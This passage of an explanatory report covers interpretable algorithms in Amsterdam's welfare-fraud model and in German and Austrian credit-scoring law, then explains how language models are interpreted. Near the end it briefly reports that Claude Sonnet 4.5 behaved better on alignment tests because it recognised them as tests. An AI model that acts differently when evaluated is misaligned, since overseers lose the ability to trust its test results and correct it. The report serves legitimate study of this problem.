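The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. A case with a weight of 2, for example, affects training as if it appeared twice. Among cases labelled investigation worthy, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among the other cases. This made the model less likely to associate the features of non-Western applicants with the investigation-worthy label.

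In tests, the two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting had widened a gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not examined.

### The live pilot

Sources differ on when the pilot ran. The city had planned to start in March 2023. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was written during the pilot and gives April to July. A later summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The platform's dates seem the most likely, since its summary comes from the city and was written after the pilot ended, but Lighthouse Reports may have analysed a shorter period.

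The pilot ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The first model had been biased the other way on both counts. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed.

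In its own, more favourable evaluation, the city concluded that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produce fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It is hard to tell who is right about performance because accounts of the pilot differ. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports maintains that the model had fully replaced the old process, which would rule out a direct comparison.

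"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose that half of the applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A gap of 22% would then mean about 26 extra women wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 8% of the time. The real numbers may differ, but the pilot was too small to prove discrimination with much confidence or to rule it out.

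In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

### What readability contributed

Because the model was readable, journalists could build a hypothetical applicant and follow how the model would score them, without the disputes over post-hoc methods that arise with loan refusals. Openness also helped before the pilot, when the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to using year of birth as a risk factor and the developers removed it.

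Readability helped less in finding the bias. Nationality was not one of the model's 15 features, so no curve could show how it treated foreigners. The asthma pattern was visible because asthma was a feature. In Amsterdam, someone had to count the wrongful flags in each group, which would also work for a black-box model. Lighthouse Reports had already found bias in Rotterdam's welfare algorithm, which the city had never tested for disproportionate flagging of vulnerable groups.

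The audit of Smart Check therefore depended mainly on the city's willingness to share code and results. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier split of the data. Even so, outsiders got far more evidence about Smart Check than defendants had about COMPAS.

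Making the model readable could not correct any bias in its labels either. A curve that rises with the number of addresses would look the same whether people who move often make more mistakes on their applications or caseworkers were more suspicious of them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, acknowledges that bias in labels or variables would challenge any method, including additive models.

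The difference between the training cases and ordinary applicants caused another problem, part of which was easy to fix. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. In an additive model, the standard correction changes only one number, the baseline. If half of the training cases but only 7% of real applicants merit investigation, and the groups are otherwise alike, the baseline should fall by about 2.59, which would lower the invented applicant's score from 57% to about 9%. But the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the true rate. A new baseline also would not fix the curves, which the software had learned from people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate.

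### Whether to build it at all

These repairs would not have satisfied some critics. In March 2022, the Participation Council called for an end to the project. It argued that screening everyone's data was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to groups such as women with a migration background. He also questioned whether a city may use past data to judge future behaviour that it fundamentally cannot predict.

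Benefit recipients may be harder to persuade than officials expect. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI decisions than other people. Promising an appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly. The surveys did not test readable models, but they suggest that better procedures alone would not have persuaded the Council.

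Several people who worked on Smart Check thought the city gave up too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Shelving the model avoided a new source of discrimination, but the city had made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias.

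Berkers's argument is a strong one for testing caseworkers as carefully as the city tested the model, but a weaker one for bringing back Smart Check, which was trained on those caseworkers' past suspicions. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it. Such a model would need labels too, and could miss some groups more often than others, but a mistaken flag would lead to an offer of help instead of an investigation.

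## Credit scores in Germany and Austria: trade secrets against the right to an explanation

Amsterdam chose to publish its model, but SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, defended the secrecy of its formula for years. In March 2026 it finally launched a score whose points anyone can look up, though most of its customers were still using the older scores, which remain secret. SCHUFA's scores affect nearly every adult in Germany, because it holds data on about 68 million people, and banks, phone companies and online shops consult it before they agree to a contract.

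### When a score counts as a decision

In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a woman's demand to know how the credit bureau SCHUFA had calculated her score. Her application for a car loan had at first failed because SCHUFA supplied incorrect information. The court held that SCHUFA had to tell her which of her data it stored and which of them it used in the score. It treated the general method, including the weights and the groups of people with whom SCHUFA compared her, as a trade secret.

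In 2022 SCHUFA launched an online simulator that gave some insight into its method. It had seven questions and covered 1,800 combinations of answers. Basic Thinking (2022) pointed out that the result was only a simulation and that the formula stayed secret.

By then the GDPR had changed the law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Article 15(1)(h) gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision.

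Credit bureaus argued that they only supplied a score and that the bank decided whether to lend. This left applicants with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on that score to decide about a contract.

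### A phone contract for ten euros

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU then ruled on what a credit bureau has to explain. The case came from Vienna, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court and claimed trade secrecy. It lost in October 2019, and the judgment became final. D&B had told CK nothing about its method except that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused because it considered that D&B had done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing new since losing the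 case.

The information D&B had given her also contradicted what had happened. It included a score that showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had judged her unable to afford €10 a month. Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what D&B would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
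- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

D&B should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With the first four items, a specialist could recompute her score. The list of other scores would show whether D&B had used that formula or had produced it afterwards to fit her case.

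### Simple, true and no excuse for complexity

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision works and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The court did not adopt the expert's list as a general standard.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise or easy to understand. But a company must still explain its decision when the calculations are complicated. The English text of the judgment says that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the company used that data.

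The words "actually applied" make it a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful to the method used. D&B's account of equal weighting was simple enough, but it accompanied a good score, so it could not explain a bad one. The CJEU added that D&B would have to explain the difference between the two results if the Vienna court confirmed that they differed.

A bureau that uses a deep neural network would struggle to meet both halves of this standard. It could produce a short explanation with SHAP or LIME, but it would then have to defend the claim that this explanation describes the procedure actually applied. A points score avoids the problem because a short description of it can also be complete. The judgment gives bureaus a reason to prefer readable models, though it does not ban complicated ones.

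### Showing the secret to a court

D&B had relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's in each case and decides whether all, some or none of it must be disclosed.

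This procedure gives the judge more information than Wisconsin's judges had in the COMPAS case, where they learned from the warning about trade secrecy only that something was missing. A court or authority that has the formula can check whether the company's explanation is true, which no applicant can do from the explanation alone. The company does not have to reveal the formula to its competitors.

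The procedure depends on who checks. The City of Vienna had accepted D&B's silence, and in 2020 the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse accepted SCHUFA's standard information as sufficient. Both could have protected the applicant but sided with the company. An authority also needs staff who can test a scoring model, and it normally gets involved only after a complaint.

Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) argue in *Explaining credit scores* that the CJEU undervalued the formula. Consumers may not be able to read it, but specialists could simplify it for them, audit it or help them sue. The objection has force, though the CJEU ruled only that a formula is not a sufficient explanation. The judgment does not stop a court from ordering disclosure of the formula or passing it to an expert.

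### Counterfactuals: several true answers to one question

The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

Suppose a bureau gives every phone customer 30 points, adds 3 for each year at their current address and 2 for each year with their bank, and deducts 8 for each credit inquiry in the past 12 months. The phone company accepts anyone with at least 35 points. An applicant has lived at the same address for one year, has been with the same bank for three and has two recent inquiries. The score is 30 + 3 + 6 − 16 = 23, so the company refuses the contract. Any of these changes would have reversed the refusal:

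| Change | New score | Distance, counting each year and inquiry as 1 | Distance, adjusted for typical differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inquiries instead of two | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| Five years at the address instead of one | 35 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Nine years with the bank instead of three | 35 | 6 | 0.6 |
| One inquiry instead of two, and five years with the bank instead of three | 35 | 3 | 1.2 |

All four statements are true. To pick out the smallest change, software needs a measure of distance, such as

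*d*(*x*, *c*) = Σ*ⱼ* |*xⱼ* − *cⱼ*| / *sⱼ*

where *x* is the applicant, *c* is the changed version and *sⱼ* is the scale for feature *j*. If every scale is 1, the smallest change is to have made no inquiries. Developers often set the scale to the amount by which people typically differ. If that is ten years for the address and the bank, and one for inquiries, the smallest change is to have lived at the address for longer. The applicant sees neither the scales nor the three explanations that the software discarded.

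A counterfactual also changes some features while holding the others fixed, though in real life they seldom stay fixed. One year without new inquiries would be enough for the applicant, because the old inquiries would lapse while both other features grew by a year, giving a score of 30 + 6 + 8 = 44. If the applicant hears about the address, however, they might think that they have to wait four years.

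Langenbucher and Bauer worry that a bureau with sole access to the model can exploit this freedom, much as a lender that refuses a woman a loan can mention her income and leave out her gender. They propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that would inspect the model directly and produce standard explanations on request. This would deal with the conflict of interest and go further than the CJEU's procedure, in which an independent party examines the model only if there is a dispute.

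They also argue that counterfactuals protect trade secrets, because an explanation of one decision seldom reveals the whole model. This argument is more convincing for complicated models than for simple ones. A competitor could work out from the second and third rows of the table that four years at an address count for about as much as six years with a bank. A few dozen such explanations would reveal most of the formula.

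### A score of 85.96 percent

The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden had referred the 2023 SCHUFA case to the CJEU and had to decide it after the CJEU's two rulings. The marketing news site PPC Land describes the resulting 137-page judgment of November 19, 2025.

The plaintiff had applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 EasyCredit loan in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, calculated with a model made for this product, and the bank turned him down. SCHUFA had no record of payment problems, and he had met his mortgage obligations. TeamBank classed the score as "significantly increased to high risk", though a layman might think 85.96% was a good result. If the percentage estimates the chance that a customer will pay, about one in seven customers with this score would default.

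SCHUFA's explanation was that EasyCredit borrowers default more often than other borrowers. That describes the group, but it does not explain why this applicant did badly. The court therefore required SCHUFA to:

- identify the categories of data that it had actually used, and whether they included his neighbourhood
- explain why these data help to predict repayment
- rank them by their influence on his score, starting with the strongest
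- explain how changes in his data would have altered the score
- explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk

SCHUFA may still withhold its formulas, exact coefficients and comparison groups. The court did not accept its secrecy argument, partly because SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that it would publish the points of its next score. The court ordered the Hessian authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority choose how. It also allowed an appeal.

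The applicant would have learned much more from a ranking than from the general information SCHUFA had provided, but he could not have used it to recompute the score. He would still have needed someone with access to the model to check that the ranking was right.

### The Federal Court of Justice returns to the question

On October 21, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on four further claims against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, describes one of them. The plaintiff had received a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous 12 months. For inquiries from the same bank, the estimated probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. In its letter, SCHUFA rated each type of data on a scale from "++" to "–" but did not explain why the estimates differed.

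The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain more. The Federal Court overturned that order and sent all four cases back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. SCHUFA formally won, but much of the Federal Court's reasoning favours the applicants.

SCHUFA won because the Dresden judges had not examined whether the score had harmed the plaintiff. The right to an explanation applies only if another company relied heavily on the score when deciding about a contract. This could exclude the "basic score" that SCHUFA formerly calculated for consumers, since SCHUFA says it never sent that score to anyone else.

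Proving reliance is difficult for someone who cannot see how a bank makes its decisions, so the court eased the burden of proof. A plaintiff must establish that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. SCHUFA must cast doubt on that presumption, and cannot do so just by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves. Six higher regional courts had set a stricter standard.

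If the right applies, SCHUFA must explain how it rates each type of data and how it weights the types. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. It need not disclose a complex formula or every step of the calculation, but it cannot avoid explaining by claiming trade secrecy in general terms. In 2014 the same court had treated the weights as part of the trade secret. Applicants can now learn something about them, though probably not the exact numbers.

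### Are general statistics personal data?

An Austrian applicant relied instead on the general right to receive one's personal data, which Article 15 contains alongside the right to an explanation. He argued that the statistics a credit bureau had used to calculate his score were his personal data, because the bureau had chosen them according to his age and place of residence. A lower court agreed in November 2025 and ordered the bureau to disclose them.

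Austria's Supreme Administrative Court reversed that decision on June 11, 2026, according to PPC Land. The court held that a person's score is personal data, and so is any probability that a company assigns to an individual. General economic statistics are not, even if the company uses them to calculate that probability. For example, if a bureau used a region's average default rate, the same figure would apply to everyone who lives there.

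The distinction is reasonable, but it makes scores harder for applicants to check. Someone could receive all the data about themselves and still lack the statistics the bureau used to turn that data into a bad score. The court left open whether a bureau must disclose such statistics under Article 15(1)(h), as part of the logic of the decision. The CJEU's wording suggests that a bureau must at least explain how it used them, if they were part of the procedure actually applied.

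### Twelve criteria and their points

SCHUFA introduced its new score on March 17, 2026. Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* reports that SCHUFA reduced about 250 data points to 12 criteria. SCHUFA gives each criterion points and adds them up to a score between 100 and 999. It promises that consumers and companies will see the same score.

The following example applies real scoring points to an invented person. The points for payment problems come from Huertas, and the rest come from SCHUFA's descriptions of its criteria, including *Age of the oldest bank contract* and *Age of the oldest credit card*.

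| Criterion | Person's situation | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | None | 264 | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | 10 years | 49 | 69 |
| Oldest credit card | 5 years | 59 | 81 |
| Current address | 3 months | 0 | 94 |
| Account and card inquiries in the past 12 months | None | 117 | 117 |
| Inquiries outside banking in the past 12 months | One | 99 | 99 |
| Total for these six criteria | | 588 | 724 |

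The other six criteria can contribute up to 275 points. If this person got 200 for them, the score would be 788.

This model is additive, like Amsterdam's Smart Check, but it has no terms for pairs of features, so anyone can work out a counterfactual by hand. Someone with three or more account and card inquiries in a year gets no points for them, and SCHUFA counts several inquiries within 28 days as one. If this person had applied for cards three times in a year, each more than 28 days apart, the score would be 788 − 117 = 671, assuming nothing else changed.

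The published points also show some odd incentives. Someone without a credit card gets 24 points for that criterion. After getting a first card, they get no points for six months, then 14, and 23 after a year. They therefore have fewer points than before for over a year, even if they always pay on time. People could not have discovered this from SCHUFA's older descriptions, which list general types of data that can affect a score, such as "credit utilization".

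Outsiders can also check some of SCHUFA's claims. SCHUFA puts the weight of inquiries at around 20%, half their weight in the old score for banks. The two inquiry criteria in the table account for 216 of the 999 points, or 21.6%, which is consistent with the 20% figure.

### What publishing the points leaves out

The new score's accuracy is harder to check. SCHUFA maintains that it predicts well and that customers' tests have confirmed this, but Huertas reports the claim without a figure. Without a measure such as the AUC for both the old and the new score, outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy SCHUFA gave up for readability, if any. Huertas advises lenders to examine whether 12 criteria are enough for their purposes.

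Adoption by lenders is only indirect evidence. SCHUFA says that around 25% of the companies that used its industry scores have switched to the new score, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expects 50% of the companies, including 25 of the 100 largest customers, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their banking supervisor's approval to change, so slow adoption does not necessarily mean that they distrust the new score. SCHUFA will keep the six old industry scores available until the end of 2028.

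Until then, an applicant may see a good score in SCHUFA's app while the bank uses a different one. CK's situation was similar, except that SCHUFA has announced the overlap. If a bank refuses an applicant because of an old score, the applicant still has to rely on the right to an explanation.

Even a lender that uses the new score does not have to publish its threshold. The person with 671 points can calculate what they would have scored without the card applications, but cannot tell whether the bank would then have approved the loan. The bank may also consider income and other information of its own.

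The points also do not reveal the repayment records from which SCHUFA derived them. SCHUFA justifies the address criterion by saying that, statistically, people who have moved recently run into payment difficulties more often. Without the records, outsiders cannot test whether a recent move should earn 94 points fewer than 20 years in the same home. SCHUFA may be able to publish its points because competitors lack these records. A competitor can copy the table in minutes, but it would still need payment data on 68 million people to calculate their scores.

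### Complaints about a readable score

According to SCHUFA's own figures, reported by Huertas, 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class under the new system, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If 8% of 68 million people moved down, that would be more than five million people.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, the federation of Germany's consumer advice centres, analyses complaints that consumers brought to the centres from March to May 2026. The centres record particularly striking cases, so the federation warns that these complaints don't show how common such problems are.

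One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to a score of 695. Others had lost points because they had moved home or switched to a cheaper bank. When a man asked SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address, it told him to provide an official certificate, which he would have to pay for. Several people asked why their score had changed and received only general information.

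Some of these complaints are about the criteria themselves, so no explanation would resolve them. The rich man's score can be correct under SCHUFA's rules, because savings are not among the 12 criteria. Publishing the rules lets people argue about whether the rules are sensible, as with the Florida rule list.

Other complaints arise from the change of system. People can use the published points to understand their new score, but not why it is worse than their old one, because the old formula is still secret. People who switch contracts can also lose points. If someone closes a 20-year-old account and their next-oldest bank contract is one year old, their points for the age of their oldest bank contract fall from 69 to 12 once the old account no longer counts. The federation reports no general reply from SCHUFA to its analysis, but notes that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for people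 who switch contracts. Data protection law may not allow SCHUFA to keep using an old contract after it ends.

### Section 37a and the address

A new section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect on November 20, 2026. It creates an exception to the GDPR's ban on automated decisions for credit bureaus and other scorers that comply with its conditions. The version that parliament's legal committee approved in April, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), prohibits scores that use:

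- age, sex or name
- sensitive data as the GDPR defines them, such as health or ethnic origin
- data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data

On request, the scorer must disclose the data and criteria it used, the relative weights of the most influential criteria, the significance of the score, and who received it. Applicants can also contest a decision and have a human make it. The rule on weights goes beyond the 2014 ruling and roughly matches what the CJEU and the Wiesbaden court required.

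Two of these phrases may cause trouble because they closely match wording that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague in October. The Dresden order had referred to the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" and to the score's "significance". The court also held that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of a score's significance, so the German law may give applicants a new right. Judges will have to decide what "significance" means in practice. A useful explanation would include the share of people with similar scores who later defaulted.

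The ban on address data seems to conflict with SCHUFA's criterion for time at the current address, which is worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA has to know the address to calculate this time, though it might argue that the length of time reveals nothing about where someone lives. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) had objected in February to a ban without exceptions.

The ban on using age is easier to comply with but may achieve less. Banks generally grant overdrafts only to adults, so a 22-year-old is unlikely to have had one for more than four years and gets at most about 23 of the 69 points available for the age of the oldest bank contract. One complainant of that age told the advice centres that SCHUFA was treating young people's normal circumstances as risks. As with nationality in Amsterdam, leaving out a feature does not remove its effect if other features are closely related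 to it.

Scorers can also try to avoid the new section. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities, the section applies directly only to automated decisions, and companies can still use the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent. But the authorities expect companies to consider the section's lists of prohibited data for other scores too, whenever they have to justify their use of personal data.

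### Article 86 and the lender's part

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right to an explanation. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring. If a company bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision significantly harms someone, the company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The person does not have to prove that the decision was fully automated, so Article 86 could help when a bank employee made the final choice. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

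The EU has postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so applicants probably cannot make much use of it before then. It may also not cover every score, because a fixed table of 12 criteria might be too simple to count as AI under the Act. Where it does apply, the lender will have to explain its own part in a refusal, which a table of SCHUFA's points cannot show.

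## Large language models: reading the internal computation

Anyone can work out SCHUFA's new score by hand because the whole rule is a table of 12 criteria, but not even the company that built a large language model can work out its output this way. Anthropic has every weight of its Claude models and can record every number they compute, but its researchers still need experiments to find out how a model arrived at a single word.

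A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Attention layers move information between tokens. Other layers, made of the same kind of simple neurons as other deep networks, process the information at each token.

### More concepts than neurons

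Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a network much harder to read than if each neuron responded to only one. The most famous example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is *superposition*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The pattern of activity that represents one concept is called an *internal feature*.

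Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative, and has to represent three concepts:

| Internal feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so its value alone may not identify the concept. A value of −0.5 could mean that the text is in French or that it is a poem. The values of both neurons together do identify the concept. A feature's strength is the sum of each neuron's activity multiplied by the feature's entry in the table, with negative totals replaced by zero. For a French text, this gives 1 for French and 0 for Texas and poetry.

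The arrangement works only if few concepts are present at once. For a French text about Texas, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both features measure 0.5 instead of 1. For a French poem about Texas, the three patterns cancel out, and all three features measure 0. Real models have thousands of numbers in each activation, which leaves room for a great many patterns that barely overlap. However, researchers don't have the table for a real model, so they have to work out the patterns from the activations.

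### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find these patterns. Its *encoder* turns an activation *h* into a list *a* of feature strengths, and its *decoder* uses them to rebuild the activation:

*a* = max(0, *W*ₑ*h* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *W*𝒹*a* + *c*

Each column of *W*𝒹 is the pattern for one feature, like a row of the table above. Training adjusts the weights *W*ₑ and *W*𝒹 and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise

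‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ*ᵢ* *aᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size.

Without the penalty, different sets of feature strengths could rebuild the same activation equally well. In the two-neuron example, the activation for Texas is (1, 0). A strength of 1 for Texas rebuilds it exactly, but so do strengths of 2 for Texas, 1 for French and 1 for poetry, because the three patterns cancel out when added in equal amounts. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the one with a single feature.

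The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. Lowering the strength for Texas from 1 to 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty from 0.1 to 0.095, so the total falls from 0.1 to 0.0975. Researchers therefore have to choose between a more accurate reconstruction and a more readable one.

Training produces features without names. A person or another model labels a feature by reading passages where it is active and looking for what they have in common.

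### From Dallas to Austin

*Circuit tracing* connects a model's active features to explain how they produced an answer, which a list of the features alone does not do. It uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a *transcoder*, which predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that ordinary sparse autoencoders are less suitable because their features usually combine a huge number of neurons. Each neuron has its own non-linear step, so tracing one feature back to another soon becomes unmanageable.

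Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published their version in March 2025. It works as follows:

1. Train transcoders to imitate all the neuron layers of the model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had 30 million features.
2. Run a prompt through the original model. Record where its attention layers looked and how far the transcoders' predictions were off.
3. Build a *replacement model* for this prompt, with features in place of neurons. Copy the recorded attention, and add *error terms* to make up for the transcoders' mistakes. Its output then matches the original exactly.
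4. For every pair of connected features, multiply the activity of the earlier one by the strength of the connection. The result is the earlier feature's contribution to the later one.
5. Draw these contributions as a network of nodes and arrows, called an *attribution graph*, and remove the parts with little influence on the output.
6. Group similar features by hand, and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

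Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 0.4 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It then contributes 1.2 to the "Austin" feature's total input, which is the sum of all such contributions. For a single prompt, the replacement model is therefore additive at each step, much like Amsterdam's Smart Check, but a different prompt needs a different graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first identified the state as Texas.

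The graph contained both a two-step route from Dallas to "Austin" and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also contributed to "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

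This experiment is much stronger evidence than a heat map on an X-ray because it tested a specific prediction based on the graph, and the original model's output changed as predicted. But it shows only that the Texas step matters, not how much of the answer came from the shortcut.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas prompt as an example from among their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

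Ameisen and colleagues measured some of the gaps on a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the error terms, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt through features, and the rest came from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

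Smaller graphs are easier to read but explain less. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the inputs to its important nodes, and a graph with 27 nodes accounted for 58%. Even after the researchers remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. They write that understanding one takes "considerable time and effort".

Attention causes a different kind of gap, because the method copies which tokens the model attended to without explaining why it attended to them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph attributed this answer to a feature active on the token for option B, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer. If a bank asked a language model to choose between "approve"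 and "refuse", a graph could omit the reason in the same way.

The method can fail completely on unusual prompts. In another test, the researchers used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for malicious code, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request.

### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

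Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. A label such as "promotes the word *during*" therefore omits some further condition on when the feature is active.

More fundamentally, a method may find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to photographs of people. They cite reports that sparse autoencoders, and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Guided Backpropagation failed a similar test on images. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

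In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made research on them a lower priority, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team described a wider move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It now prefers to work on problems that matter directly for safety and where it can measure progress.

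*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses an example from Anthropic to show that a partial understanding of a model can be enough to correct a misleading test result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's team found a pattern of activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

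Defenders of circuit tracing similarly argue, in an article on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, that current tools are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions. This is true of questions like the one about Dallas, where an experiment can confirm the answer, but the claim is harder to defend for the three quarters of prompts where the graph gave no satisfying explanation.

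In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He blames the unreadable neurons in one early image model on faults in its design and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size, he found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He also believes researchers can now understand most neurons in very large language models.

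Goodfire has some evidence for language models too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. It also cautions that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to those companies' private designs. If Cammarata is right, researchers could skip the sparse autoencoder and study neurons directly, which would remove one source of error. They would still have to explain how very many readable neurons combined to produce one answer.

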